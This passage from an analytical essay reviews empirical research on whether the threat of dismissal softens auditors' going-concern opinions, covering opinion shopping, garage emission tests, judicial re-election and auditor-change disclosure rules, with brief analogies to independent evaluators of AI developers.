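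Cowle and Rowe got similar results when they compared each office with itself over time, which makes it less likely that offices with many adverse opinions grew slowly just because they had weak clients or poor staff. The results were also similar when they excluded clients that the auditor had chosen to leave.

Another of their findings is less persuasive. They found that clients with clean opinions who left an office that had given adverse opinions to other clients tended to move to offices that gave proportionately fewer. A client that chose its new office at random would often do the same, because the comparison includes only departures from offices that had given at least one adverse opinion.

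The clients that stayed away seem to have been the riskier ones. For each adverse opinion an office issued, the share of its clients with an above-normal risk of misstated accounts fell by about one percentage point. This partly makes up for the business a strict office loses, since safer clients are less likely to get it sued.

Going-concern opinions may put off other clients less than reports of weak internal controls do, because a company's losses are usually visible before the auditor mentions them, while weak controls may not be. If they put off other clients just as much, the lost business could cost an office more than the added risk of dismissal, since an added 10% risk of losing one client costs, on average, a tenth of that client's future profit. AI evaluators would be more exposed than auditors to losing other clients this way, because they have so few leading developers to work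 for.

### How large is the threat, and how much of it is retaliation?

The best available estimate of d for American auditors of distressed companies is about 0.1, which is a modest threat. In the earlier example with 100 auditors, a d of 0.1 raised the threshold for speaking from 9% to 13% and prevented no warnings.

One reason the figure could be too low is that auditors who were sure they would be dismissed may have kept quiet about their doubts, as in the earlier example of tolerant and harsh companies.

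Some companies also dismiss their auditor before the auditor can report. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, studied American dismissals from 1996 to 1998 and found that companies strategically dismissed auditors who were more likely than their successors to give an unfavourable opinion. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, when a company would have a better idea of what the auditor was going to write. If the previous year's opinion was clean, such a dismissal counts as a switch without an adverse opinion, which raises the rate in the comparison group and makes d look smaller.

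If 17% of companies switch auditors after a going-concern opinion and 5.5% would have switched anyway, retaliation for the opinion can explain at most about two-thirds of the switches. The share is smaller if new managers, fee disputes or auditors' private knowledge explain part of the gap. Attempts to identify companies' motives have found much lower shares, but they looked for opinion shopping, not punishment in general. Choi and colleagues report that Smith (1986) examined 139 switches after unfavourable opinions and suspected shopping in only five. Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 17% of all auditor dismissals, including those with no adverse opinion beforehand.

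These studies support the claim that a going-concern opinion makes dismissal more likely, but they do not show how many dismissals were meant as punishment. The motive makes little difference to an auditor deciding what to write, because the auditor loses the same fees whether the client is angry or looking for a milder auditor. The motive matters more to anyone who wants to ban retaliation, because they would have to prove it.

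## Do companies that change auditors get a milder opinion?

Dismissing an auditor over a bad opinion helps a company only if the next auditor is milder, so the strength of the threat of dismissal depends partly on whether successors are milder.

Early American studies suggested that changing auditors did not lead to a milder opinion. As Desai and colleagues recount, Chow and Rice found that companies that switched auditors after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another than companies that stayed. Krishnan (1994) and Krishnan and Stephens (1995) also found no improvement after a switch, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. The raw figures are similar in later data from Choi and colleagues, who studied 30,333 annual records of American companies from 2004 to 2012. Companies with a going-concern opinion received another the next year in 84% of cases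 if they kept their auditor and in 82% if they switched.

### The opinion a company would have received

*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000), a study of British companies, argued that comparing opinions before and after a switch can't show whether shopping works. Suppose 100 companies received clean opinions last year, but their finances have since got worse. Their current auditors would give 40 of them a going-concern opinion this year. All 100 companies switch, and the new auditors give only 25. The before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 0 to 25, so switching would seem to have failed, even though 15 fewer companies received a going-concern opinion than if they had all kept their auditors.

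Companies choose whether to change auditors, so comparing those that switched with those that stayed doesn't solve the problem. Companies may stay because they expect a good opinion from their current auditor, or leave because they expect a bad one. We should instead compare the opinion a company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Nobody can observe that hypothetical opinion, so Lennox estimated it.

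The method has three steps:

1. Build a statistical model of audit opinions, using companies that kept their auditor as well as companies that switched. The model estimates how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on last year's opinion, on the company's size, profits and debts, and on whether the auditor is new. It also allows new auditors to give last year's opinion a different weight than current auditors do.
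2. Use the model to predict two probabilities for every company, one for staying and one for switching.
3. Test whether companies switch more often when the model predicts a lower risk from switching, after allowing for size, financial health and other ordinary reasons to change auditors.

A company might have a 40% risk of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 25% risk if it switches. If it switches, the method counts the decision as shopping, even if the new auditor then gives an unfavourable opinion. Another company might have a 10% risk if it stays and a 15% risk if it switches. Staying would also fit the pattern of shopping, because it carries the lower risk. If companies didn't care about the opinion, the first company would be no more likely to switch than the second, other things being equal.

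### Britain and America in the 1990s

Lennox applied the method to British companies between 1988 and 1994 and found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to change auditors. Opinion shopping should have been harder in the United States, because companies there had to promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange at all. But Lennox found the same result in 19,273 American records from 1996 to 1998. That sample included 828 auditor dismissals and excluded resignations. About nine in ten of its unfavourable opinions were going-concern opinions.

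The American estimates imply that switching auditors could make a large difference to a company's risk of an unfavourable opinion. If a company had received such an opinion the year before and had a 40% risk of another from the same auditor, switching would have lowered the risk to about 18%. For a company that had received a clean opinion and had a 5% risk with the same auditor, switching would have raised the risk to about 7%.

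These opposite effects could explain why earlier researchers found no effect. In the 142 dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping, the predicted risk fell by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other 686, it rose by 1.7 points. Across all the dismissals, the predicted risk fell by an average of less than 2 points, which is easy to miss.

Lennox's estimate that shopping motivated 17% of dismissals comes from the 142 dismissals, but it is weaker evidence about motives than it seems. In the version of the model that Lennox used for the predictions, last year's opinion alone determines whether a switch helps or hurts, so every dismissal after an unfavourable opinion counts as shopping and no other dismissal does. Some of the companies counted as shopping probably had other motives, such as saving money. Of the 163 companies in the sample that gave a reason for the dismissal, 55 said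 they wanted lower fees. But the estimate also leaves out any company that dismissed its auditor to avoid a first unfavourable opinion.

The total effect was also small. An 18-point reduction across 142 dismissals means that companies avoided about 26 unfavourable opinions in three years, while auditors gave 1,321. Even if every dismissal was an attempt at opinion shopping, the practice removed only about 2% of the warnings investors would otherwise have seen.

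These dismissals also came later, an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. A company might dismiss its auditor late because it is waiting to see what the auditor is likely to write, needs time to find a more agreeable one, or wants to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Lennox suggested banning late changes for these reasons.

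However, switching auditors very late, during year-end fieldwork, does not reliably produce a clean opinion. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) examined American switches from 2003 to 2017, about 10% of which happened during this period of the audit. These late switchers were more likely than other switchers to receive a going-concern opinion from the new auditor. They were riskier companies, so they might not have received a milder opinion by staying with their old auditor.

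### What audit committees did about it

American companies had to disclose whether their audit committee had recommended or approved a change of auditor, so Lennox could check whether committees resisted opinion shopping. Among 684 dismissals at companies with a committee, the committee approved 38% of those attributed to opinion shopping and 65% of the rest.

A missing approval could mean that the committee objected, or that nobody asked it. Lennox tried to tell which by counting meetings, assuming that a committee meets more often when it deals with a dismissal. Committees met about as often in the year of a suspected shopping dismissal as in the year of any other dismissal, so Lennox concluded that they had taken part and disapproved. The evidence is indirect, since committees meet for many reasons, but it suggests that they weren't simply inactive.

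Even if the committees disapproved, every company in the sample dismissed its auditor. Lennox had no data on cases in which a committee objected and the company kept its auditor, so the study can't show how often committees prevent a dismissal.

Some committee members may have lost their positions too. Independent members left more often when the model predicted that their committee had disapproved, but members with ties to management did not leave significantly more often. Financial trouble doesn't seem to explain the departures, because the result held after Lennox controlled for it, and directors outside the audit committee did not leave at a higher rate. Companies did not disclose whether the members resigned in protest or managers forced them out. If managers forced them out, the companies were removing these overseers for trying to protect the auditor.

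### After the 2002 reforms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees the job of choosing the auditor, which might have made opinion shopping harder. *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) compared 2001 with 2004 and 2005 and found that shopping had become less common but had not stopped. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), the same four researchers later studied a longer period and found that shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006 but then returned to its earlier level.

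Desai and colleagues also found successful shopping in their American sample from 2004 to 2015, with weaker evidence for switches to one of the four biggest audit firms. Their result is highly statistically significant, but we can learn little from it about whether switching works. The third step of their method adjusts for nearly everything that went into the predictions, such as the company's size and bankruptcy risk, so the only information left in the predicted benefit of switching is whether the company received a going-concern opinion last year. When Desai and colleagues reran the third step with last year's opinion in place of the predicted benefit, the strength of the result was identical to two decimal places. The test therefore confirms only that companies switch more often after a going-concern opinion.

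Switching auditors seems to do very little to help companies avoid a going-concern opinion. The study's coefficients and averages imply that, for a typical company that received one the year before, switching changed the chance of another by less than one percentage point. They also imply that switching raised the chance of a going-concern opinion by roughly six points for a typical company with a clean opinion the year before.

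That is much less than the large reduction in Lennox's American estimates. The reforms may have made new auditors stricter, but the samples also differ, since Desai and colleagues studied only distressed companies.

Choi and colleagues classed 1,004 of 2,524 auditor switches from 2004 to 2012 as opinion shopping. Only 83 of those 1,004 companies went from a going-concern opinion to a clean one. Others may have avoided a first going-concern opinion by switching, but nobody can count them because those opinions were never issued.

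### Are new auditors milder, or are their clients healthier?

Lennox's method depends on comparing companies that look alike in the data but made different choices about changing auditors. Suppose two companies have the same accounts and both received a going-concern opinion last year, but one is about to sign a large loan. A new auditor can decline risky clients, so it will be more willing to accept the company with the loan. That company then receives a clean opinion because its prospects are better, but in the model this looks like leniency.

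Changing auditors doesn't improve a company's finances, so Desai and colleagues thought recovery an unlikely explanation. But better finances may make it easier to change auditors. Hidden distress could also bias the results in the other direction. If the companies in the worst trouble are the ones that change auditors, their new auditors will give many bad opinions and look stricter than they are.

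In *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019) studied distressed American companies. Those that switched auditors in a way that fitted the shopping pattern were more likely to go bankrupt without a warning from the auditor, and more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Companies that fitted the pattern by staying with their auditor showed little sign of either problem. The finding on bankruptcies is evidence against the explanation that new auditors gave clean opinions because their clients were recovering, since few recovering companies should fail soon afterwards.

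That contrast is more informative than the headline figures from the study, which covered 11,628 annual records. The American Accounting Association reports that 57% of the companies shopped for opinions, but this counts any company whose decision to keep or change its auditor was the one with the lower predicted risk. A company that decided by coin toss would meet that test half the time, and a company that never thought about changing auditors would meet it if staying carried the lower risk.

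Among the companies classed as shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Some of this gap would probably exist without any shopping. A company that stays with an auditor who has already given it a going-concern opinion usually counts as a non-shopper, and it often receives another. Among the 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had clean opinions, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers, but the same problem affects these figures. The finding about switchers must also be based on few failures, since most companies don't switch auditors in a given year.

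### Compliant auditors and honest disagreement

A new auditor may give a milder opinion without giving in to pressure. Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of opinion shopping. In the first, a company thinks its auditor is too pessimistic and looks for one who honestly takes a different view. In the second, it looks for one who will yield to pressure and give a milder opinion than the auditor believes is right.

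Choi and colleagues concluded that pressure better explained the American auditor switches they studied. They reasoned that an auditor who gives in on the going-concern opinion will give in on other things too, and they found that the companies they classed as shoppers were more likely to restate their accounts later. These companies also paid fees 6% to 13% higher than other switchers did. The higher fees could have paid for extra work on a risky client, but extra work should have improved the accounts.

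Chung and her coauthors suggest that new auditors are easier to pressure because they have not yet recovered their start-up costs. They also found that audit firms that took on more of these switchers did worse audits for their other clients. This suggests some firms are lenient in general, and companies may choose them for that reason.

By contrast, a study of switches between local offices of the same audit firm supports the honest explanation. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, used American data from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies did avoid going-concern opinions by changing offices. But the successful ones were more often companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms. Their later accounts were also of higher quality. These companies seem to have been looking for an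 auditor who understood them better. Yu Hou gives the example of a financial company in Alberta that moved its audit to an office in Toronto for its expertise, in the Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*

Companies don't have to disclose a change of audit office, so one might have expected the worst behaviour there. Hou still argues for disclosure, because investors currently can't tell whether the change was made for a good reason or a bad one.

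A company can also try to change the partner in charge of its audit. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) studied this in China, where companies disclose the partners' names, and found that companies got milder opinions by influencing which partner the audit firm assigned. Companies that were economically important to the firm were more likely to succeed, as the theory of quasi-rents predicts. Companies were less likely to succeed when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, possibly because partners in a partnership generally have more of their own money at risk.

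The Chinese study also compared the partners' records and found that where a company's opinion had improved after a change of partner, the new partner was more likely than the old one to give clean opinions. This evidence is helpful because it uses opinions the partners actually gave. It doesn't settle whether the new partners were weak or just optimistic, but the companies that shopped successfully also had lower-quality earnings, which suggests weakness.

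The results were different in Spain. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms but not between partners, even though they may have preferred to change partners. An earlier version, *Opinion shopping* (García Osma, Gill de Albornoz Noguer and De las Heras Cristobal, 2016), reported that new partners seemed to bring "fresh eyes" to the accounts when a company changed partners voluntarily. Companies whose earlier attempts at shopping had failed were more likely to change firms. A change of overseer within the same organisation may therefore lead to a milder judgment in one country but not in another.

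### Evidence from the accounts

A company might also want a new auditor to accept its estimates. Accounts contain many estimates, and managers can raise profits by changing them. For example, a company that expects a $10 million machine to last five years records a cost of $2 million a year. If it decides the machine will last ten years, the annual cost falls to $1 million and its profit rises by $1 million, with no change in the business. An auditor might accept the new estimate or object to it.

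DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, collected these changes by hand from the filings of 1,528 American companies that switched auditors between 2004 and 2015. They looked for changes that managers chose to make and that raised profits. In the three years before a switch, companies reported such a change in 2% of annual records. In the three years after, the rate more than doubled, rising by about 2.5 percentage points.

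The researchers then ran the same test on changes that managers had little control over, such as those that followed the settlement of a lawsuit or a tax audit. If switching companies had just been going through an eventful period, these changes should have become more common too, but they did not. Companies that raised their profits through discretionary changes after a switch were also more likely to correct overstated profits later, and their shares did worse. They received fewer going-concern opinions, which suggests the higher profits helped them avoid bad news from the auditor.

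This is some of the best evidence that switching can lead to laxer audits, because the changes appear in the accounts and nobody has to predict an opinion that was never given. The changes could still have other causes, such as a new chief executive who might bring in both a new auditor and more optimistic estimates. The effect is also limited to a minority of companies, since more than 95% of annual records contained no such change even after a switch.

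DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knew what they were allowing. Some may have gone along with the managers, while others may not have known the company well enough to object. If an AI developer replaces an experienced evaluator, the new one could likewise be honest and still miss problems that the old one would have found.

In a related result from outside auditing, *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* found that executives at large British companies between 2002 and 2008 received bigger salary rises in years when their company changed its main pay consultant.

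Companies may also shop for leniency on other parts of an audit. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* reports that companies more often seek lenient opinions on their internal controls when investors are optimistic, and that those that do are more likely to correct their accounts later. Chou, Lin and Lin (2025), in *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes*, studied American companies from 2002 to 2018 and found that those with aggressive accounting were more likely to switch auditors even when they had received favourable opinions. These companies tended to dismiss the auditor, hire a smaller firm and continue with the same accounting. An auditor can therefore lose a client by resisting the managers' accounting choices, even without giving a bad opinion. A study that looks only at going-concern opinions would treat that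 dismissal as unrelated to bad news.

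## Do auditors and inspectors soften their judgments to avoid removal?

Companies are more likely to dismiss an auditor who doubts their survival, but that doesn't show that auditors withhold their doubts to avoid dismissal. To show this, a researcher has to find overseers who saw similar evidence, faced different threats of removal and reached different judgments. The difference in threat must also be unrelated to the evidence. If the auditors with the most to lose have the healthiest clients, they will give fewer warnings even if the threat doesn't affect their judgment.

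*Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process* (Blay, 2005) reports an online experiment in which 48 audit managers assessed whether a client would survive and then suggested an audit report. Managers who faced a high risk of losing the client read the information as more favourable and were more likely to suggest a clean report. Those who faced a high risk of a lawsuit read it as less favourable and were more likely to suggest a modified report.

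The managers' reading of the evidence accounted for the whole effect of both risks on the reports they chose. Blay took this to mean that the pressure had changed what they believed, so they probably weren't hiding doubts on purpose. This interpretation agrees with Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments on unconscious bias. But a study of 48 people could easily miss some deliberate softening, and the managers had no real fees at stake.

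Researchers have also run an experiment on real inspections, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Studies of company auditors mostly have to rely on differences that already exist.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Auditors often misjudge which companies will fail. American studies have typically found that 40% to 50% of listed companies that went bankrupt had received no going-concern opinion in their last audit report. False alarms are even more common, as about 80% to 90% of the companies that receive the opinion survive the following year.

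Auditors who faced no threat of removal would make many errors of both kinds. In the earlier example of 100 auditors with shaky clients, they would issue 40 warnings. Ten of those 40 companies would fail, so 75% of the warnings would be false alarms. Another three companies would fail without a warning, which is 23% of all failures. With an added removal risk of 0.5, the auditors would miss 69% of failures, and 60% of their warnings would be false alarms.

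The real miss rate lies between 23% and 69%. This could be because real auditors have weaker evidence than the auditors in the example, rather than because they are moderately frightened. Some companies fail because of a fraud or a cancelled loan that nobody saw coming.

Only 10% to 20% of companies that receive a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive, fail within a year. This suggests that many auditors issue the warning when failure is possible but unlikely. It is also some evidence that fear of dismissal does not severely deter them, because auditors who were that afraid would warn only about companies that were almost certain to fail.

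Auditors can also issue fewer warnings for innocent reasons. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian auditors who sold their audit clients other services, such as tax advice. Distressed clients that paid more for these services were less likely to get a going-concern opinion, which looks like softening, but higher fees were also associated with fewer errors in those opinions. The auditors may have learned more about the client through the extra work and so had less need to warn as a precaution.

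### Clients an auditor can't afford to lose

Most studies of chilling among auditors compare an auditor's more important clients with its less important ones. Reynolds and Francis studied 2,439 American companies that were audited by the biggest firms and had a loss or negative cash flow in 1996. Of these, 224 (9.2%) received a going-concern opinion.

Local audit offices gave going-concern opinions slightly more often to important clients than to equally troubled companies that mattered less. Fear of losing important clients should have had the opposite effect. The estimates imply that a client's chance of receiving the opinion would rise from 9% to about 10% if its share of the office's business rose from 7% to 17%. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the result makes it unlikely that auditors went much easier on important clients.

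Reynolds and Francis also looked at accruals, the accounting entries that make a company's profit differ from the cash it takes in. Managers can use them to make profit look better. Among 4,952 companies, the clients that mattered more to their audit office had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors gave them less leeway.

Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent a draft of the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the SEC was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Francis wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors more lenient.

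However, the study's measure of dependence is rough because it uses the logarithm of each client's sales as a stand-in for fees, and logarithms shrink large differences. A client with sales of $1 billion counts for only twice as much as one with sales of $1 million, although it surely pays far more than twice the fee. A client's score therefore depends heavily on how few listed clients its audit office has. The result still held when the researchers left out offices with fewer than three listed clients.

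Studies that used actual fees did not find softening either. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between going-concern opinions and the client's audit fees, non-audit fees or total fees. *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) found that the larger a client's share of the fees of the partner in charge of its audit, the more likely the client was to receive a going-concern opinion.

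### Why these comparisons can miss chilling

An important client can raise both the income at stake (R) and the loss from a missed failure (L) in the decision rule. With the earlier numbers (R = 4, L = 10, F = 1 and d = 0.5), the auditor warns when the chance of failure is above 27%. For a client twice as large, with R = 8 and L = 20, the threshold falls to 24%.

Without the threat of removal, the threshold for the larger client would be only 5%. But a researcher who compared these two clients would find slightly more warnings for the larger one, much as Reynolds and Francis did, and might wrongly conclude that the threat has no effect. The comparison can show whether auditors are more lenient with important clients on balance, but not how often they would warn if nobody could dismiss them.

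*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also cautions that studies may find no link because going-concern opinions and accruals are too coarse as measures to reveal one.

### Lawsuits, reputation and public scrutiny

DeFond and colleagues thought auditors resisted pressure because lawsuits and a damaged reputation would hurt them more than losing a client. If so, softening should appear where those risks are low. Hope and Langli (2007), in *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, looked for it among private companies in Norway. They counted only 40 court cases against Norwegian auditors between 1945 and 2005. Twelve concerned annual accounts and audit reports, and the auditor lost three. Private companies also attract less attention when they fail, so a bad audit does less harm to the auditor's reputation.

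Hope and Langli still found that auditors who received higher fees were no less likely to give going-concern or other unfavourable opinions, in tests that used between 17,390 and 433,176 annual records. They suggest that professional ethics may partly explain this result. Another possibility is that Norwegian companies rarely threatened to leave, since fees measure how much an auditor would lose if a client left but not how likely the client is to leave.

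*Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* did find softening. Between 1995 and 2000, individual auditors were less likely to give modified opinions to their more important clients. Between 2001 and 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to do so. This change within one country is better evidence for the role of outside penalties than a comparison between countries would be, though other things in China's economy also changed over those years.

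Public scrutiny may have had a similar but short-lived effect in the United States. Li found that in 2001 auditors treated clients they depended on for fees much like any others, but in 2003, just after the accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they gave those clients more going-concern opinions. Kao, Li and Zhang extended the data to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?* and found that the extra toughness had largely disappeared after 2003.

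Softening may also be more common in the parts of an audit that outsiders don't see. Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, studied audit adjustments in China, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These corrections are not public. Audit quality, as measured by these adjustments, was lower for clients that mattered more to the partner. An AI evaluator's choice of which tests to run, or which findings to put in the summary, is more like an audit adjustment than a going-concern opinion, because outsiders are unlikely to notice what is missing.

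### Silence to keep a company alive

An auditor may also stay silent for fear that a warning would scare off lenders and cause the company to fail. A company with an 80% chance of surviving might have only a 60% chance after the warning. An auditor who wants to protect the company's employees and shareholders could withhold the warning even if the company had no power to dismiss the auditor.

An auditor's fear that a warning will cause the company to fail can look the same as fear of removal, but job security wouldn't prevent it. Auditors who are about to leave a client anyway can help separate the two motives, because they have no future fees to protect but their warning could still sink the company. Aier and colleagues found that auditors give more going-concern opinions near the end of their time with a client, which suggests that fear of losing the client had held them back. This is weak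 evidence, because the clients may also have become riskier.

Comparing important and unimportant clients helps less, because a bankrupt client pays no fees. Even an auditor who cares only about money has more reason to worry about bankrupting a client that provides a large share of the auditor's income. Sympathy for the client's employees, however, shouldn't depend on that share.

The danger that an auditor's warning will itself cause a company to fail may be smaller than auditors believe, since Carey and his coauthors found no sign of it in Australia. If warnings do sometimes cause failures, auditors' records look better than they should, because a warning counts as a correct prediction even when it caused the collapse.

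### Emission tests at competing garages

Vehicle inspections provide a clearer test of pressure from customers. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess pollution, and the owner chooses the garage. The state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. But an owner whose car passes may come back for repairs, which bring in far more money than the test. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

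Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, on the theory that owners can switch stations more easily when a competitor is nearby. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7% of cars fail, so this is a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

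The obvious objection is that stations in crowded areas may test cleaner cars or be better at repairs. Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons to check whether pressure from customers was the real cause:

- **Stations with no customers to lose.** Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations.
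- **Cars with results that are easy to fake.** A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's internal self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick works better on the older ones. Each competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for older cars and had almost no effect for newer ones.
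- **Owners who seldom switch.** Owners of luxury cars are less likely to change stations, and competition had no clear effect on their results.
- **New stations.** Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones did. Most new stations close within two years, so they badly need customers.

Some of these comparisons have weaknesses. At the stations that test only their own vehicles, the pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby station. An effect of zero would have been more reassuring, because a drop that large suggests these stations differ from the others in ways the study didn't capture. The comparison by model year covers all older and newer cars, not just those close to the 2001 cut-off, so the difference might arise because owners of older cars are keener to shop around. But it is hard to think of one innocent explanation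 that fits all four patterns.

Competition probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Penalties were rare. In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of another 109, together about 1.5% of the number in the study.

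### Judges before a vote

In most American states, trial judges have to win elections to stay in office. In Pennsylvania, a sitting judge faces a yes-or-no retention vote every ten years, with no opponent. The date depends on when the judge took office, so it is unrelated to the facts of any particular case. Judges in the same district can be at different points in their terms, which helps to separate the effect of an approaching vote from general changes in sentencing.

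In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) analysed 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania during the 1990s. They adjusted for the defendant's characteristics, the year and the sentence that state guidelines recommended. In one analysis, they compared each judge only with the same judge at other times, so differences between strict and lenient judges couldn't affect the result.

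Judges gave longer sentences as re-election approached. From the start of a term to the end, sentences grew by 24% to 37% of the median sentence of about 12 months. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the pressure of re-election.

They argue that judges become harsher because voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too lenient than one that was too harsh. If a judge releases someone who commits another crime, the police, the victim's family or a newspaper may publicise it. An excessive sentence attracts less attention, since nearly all prisoners say their punishment is too harsh. A judge who wants to keep the job therefore has more to fear from leniency, even if voters would dislike both errors equally. Further tests favoured this explanation over the idea that judges were already more lenient than their voters.

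The study doesn't show which sentences were right. A judge may be too lenient early in the term and about right near the end. Lawyers may also respond to the electoral calendar, since most of the defendants pleaded guilty and many had negotiated a deal with the prosecutor. But the date of a vote shouldn't affect a robber's sentence, so the pattern is good evidence that the risk of removal changes judgments.

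Huber and Gordon cite a survey of 645 judges in ten states by Aspin and Hall, who concluded that retention elections shape judges' behaviour even though judges rarely lose them. Neither a high retention rate nor a record without dismissals is therefore good evidence of independence. Judges do still face a real risk of losing office. *Electoral Connection in Court* found that judges in increasingly conservative districts did not change their sentencing and were re-elected less often.

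### Where softening appears and where it doesn't

The evidence for softening is strongest where overseers can shade a judgment with little risk of detection. New York's garages passed more cars when they faced more competition, but only where the results were easy to fake. Chinese auditors were more lenient with important clients in corrections that the public never saw, and in published opinions before the law gave investors more protection. Pennsylvania's judges sentenced in public, but voters had little information to help them tell a fair sentence from a harsh one.

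Going-concern opinions are harder to soften, because an auditor who omits one may have to defend that choice in court if the company fails. This risk could explain why large American studies have found no special leniency towards important clients. It doesn't explain why auditors in the Norwegian study, who had little to fear from the courts, were no easier on clients who paid more.

Apart from Blay's small experiment, these studies give no direct evidence that the threat of dismissal makes auditors withhold going-concern opinions. They make it unlikely that auditors are much softer on the clients they depend on most, at least in the United States and Norway. But they can't rule out that the threat makes auditors somewhat slower to warn about all their clients, because every client in the comparison could dismiss its auditor.

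## Does making dismissals public protect auditors?

A company that has to report an auditor's dismissal may decide to keep the auditor, because investors might sell their shares, lenders might ask for better terms, and other audit firms might refuse the work or charge more for it. In the earlier example based on Teoh's analysis, switching auditors could gain a company $4 million at a cost of $2 million. If disclosure added $3 million in lost trust, switching would lose the company $1 million. If the announcement was so uninformative that it added only $500,000, the company would still gain $1.5 million by switching. The protection therefore depends on how much outsiders learn from the announcement.

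### What an American company has to report

When the auditor of an American listed company leaves, the company must file a Form 8-K, the form for important events that can't wait for the next regular report. The deadline is four business days, according to SEC guidance (2024). *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, by the law firm Cooley, says companies can't report the change in their annual report instead, even if that report is due within days.

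Item 304 of Regulation S-K, which dates from 1988 and is still in force, sets out the contents. Under the text in the SEC's *Subpart 229.300*, the company must disclose:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or lost the job through dismissal
- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports was unfavourable, which includes a going-concern paragraph
- whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change
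- any disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years or since
- certain other events, such as a warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it

The SEC defines a disagreement broadly. It includes any difference of opinion, even without an argument, that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had not been resolved. The company must report the disagreement even if it was resolved as the auditor wanted. The definition excludes early differences that disappeared once the auditor had more facts, so a company has some room to decide that a dispute was only a misunderstanding.

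Item 304 also targets opinion shopping. If a company asked its new auditor before hiring it what opinion it might give, and the answer was important to an accounting decision, the company must disclose the conversation. If the company disagreed with its old auditor and soon afterward accounts for a similar transaction in a way that auditor would have rejected, it must also disclose this and how much difference it made to the accounts.

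The former auditor can then respond. The company has to send the auditor the disclosure by the day of filing and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The company should file the letter within ten business days, and no more than two business days after receiving it. Under earlier SEC guidance (2008), the company must disclose if the auditor refuses to write one.

Nothing on this list requires the company to explain why it dismissed the auditor.

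### Reasons in Britain, proper grounds in the EU

Section 519 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, as amended, requires the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to send the company a statement of reasons whenever the auditor leaves. A dismissed auditor has 14 days to do this, and failing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts, or to ask a court to block it. A court can block it only if the auditor is using it to get needless publicity for defamatory claims. The audit regulator also receives a copy, and if the auditor leaves before the end of its term, the company must give the regulator its own explanation.

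Before the *Companies Act 2006*, auditors had to make a statement only if they thought there was something relevant to report, according to the Act's official notes.

British shareholders can still remove an auditor at any time by an ordinary vote, under another part of the *Companies Act 2006*. The auditor can first send them its objections and speak at the meeting.

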